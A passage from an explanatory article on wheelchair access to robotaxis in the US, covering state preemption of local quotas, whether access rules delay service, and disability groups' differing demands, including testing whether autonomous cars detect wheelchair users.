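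A Missouri bill would stop cities such as St Louis from requiring that a certain share of robotaxis take wheelchairs. The bill passed one vote by 96 to 48, but it is unclear whether it has become law.

The wording of these laws is strong evidence that they block local quotas, but their effect on riders is harder to prove. Wheelchair Travel reports that Uber and Lyft offer no wheelchair service in Florida or Ohio, and that Waymo opened in Atlanta without any. Still, a company can offer more than the law requires. Waymo provides human-driven vans in San Francisco and Los Angeles, even though California's cities have no authority over robotaxis either.

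State control can also help wheelchair users. Nevada's referral rule is weak, but it applies to every robotaxi company in the state, and a legislature could pass a strong rule with the same reach. Wheelchair Travel wants any state that overrides its cities to require a minimum share of accessible vehicles in each robotaxi fleet and wait times comparable to those for standard vehicles. But the failure in Washington, D.C., shows that a government with the power to set rules may not set any, even when officials favour them.

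### Would a quota delay the service for other disabled people?

Another year without robotaxis is a real loss for a blind person if drivers keep refusing to take their guide dog. Whether a quota would cause such a delay depends on what it requires and by when.

Requiring every company to have robotaxis with ramps on its first day would probably keep Waymo out for years, since it has no such vehicle. Requiring it to provide human-driven vans would cause much less delay. Waymo would need a contractor and money, and it already has such arrangements elsewhere, although one of Streetsblog's sources called the contracts complicated. A later deadline, as in the revised D.C. bill, would let the service open while manufacturers worked on a vehicle with a ramp.

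Minnesota is the best example of access rules contributing to a delay. Its bill died after lawmakers disagreed about those rules, though they also disagreed about other amendments. In D.C., the wheelchair deadline would not have delayed the first rides. Greg Rogers estimated that paid service was unlikely to begin there before 2028 even if the bill passed, because of the budget, congressional review and required testing. Nevada's rule evidently delayed Waymo very little.

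Claims that access is impossible have also been wrong before. Carol Tyson (2025), in *DREDF Remarks on Autonomous Vehicle Policy at National Council on Disability*, recalled that the bus industry once fought wheelchair lifts, often saying they were impossible or too expensive. Lifts and ramps are now ordinary equipment on American buses. But bus drivers are there to operate the lifts and ramps, so the comparison doesn't show how long an accessible robotaxi would take.

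### What do the national groups want?

National disability organisations disagree about whether to work with Waymo or press for laws that bind it.

The National Council on Independent Living (NCIL), which represents people with all kinds of disabilities, welcomed Waymo's planned arrival in Washington, apparently in 2025, as a significant opportunity. Its executive director, Theo Braddy, set the condition that disabled people must be "at the table from day one" as partners in shaping the service. NCIL planned to hold public forums with Waymo, run focus groups and have disabled people test the service.

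NCIL set a condition about consultation but did not ask for a ramp, a quota or a date. It praised several of Waymo's features, none of which would let someone board in a wheelchair.

The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), a legal advocacy group, does not believe that companies will provide access unless the law requires it. Tyson, its government affairs liaison, told a federal advisory council in August 2025 that companies had paid for research and set up disability advisory councils but had not prioritised wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Waymo's record with the Ojai supports DREDF's view, because the company consulted disability groups for years and still launched a van without a ramp.

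Tyson endorsed a list of requests that 15 disability organisations had sent to Congress in 2023. The organisations wanted travellers with all types of disability to be considered in every federal rule on autonomous vehicles, and passengers to be able to sue for discrimination. They also asked Congress not to override state or local access rules. This would protect a quota like the one proposed in D.C., but it would not help Atlanta or St Louis, where the state is the obstacle.

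The organisations also asked that companies receive exemptions from federal vehicle rules only if their fleets included wheelchair-accessible vehicles. That could put pressure on Zoox, but probably less on Waymo, because the Ojai still has a steering wheel and so is less likely to need an exemption.

DREDF also wants assurance that the software recognises disabled people outside the car. Tyson said that modelling and anecdotes had shown autonomous vehicles speeding up instead of stopping when they encountered a wheelchair user. She attributed this to training data that often leave out many disabled people. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer in Britain, told Giles that the systems often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles. This could be dangerous because the car may predict that the wheelchair will move faster and turn differently than it does.

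Neither Tyson nor Wilk linked these errors specifically to Waymo, and anecdotes can't show how common they are. A regulator could find out by requiring each company to test its cars, by day and at night, with people using manual and power wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and to publish how often the cars failed to yield. Unlike adding a ramp, this testing would not require a new vehicle, and it would protect disabled people who never use a robotaxi.
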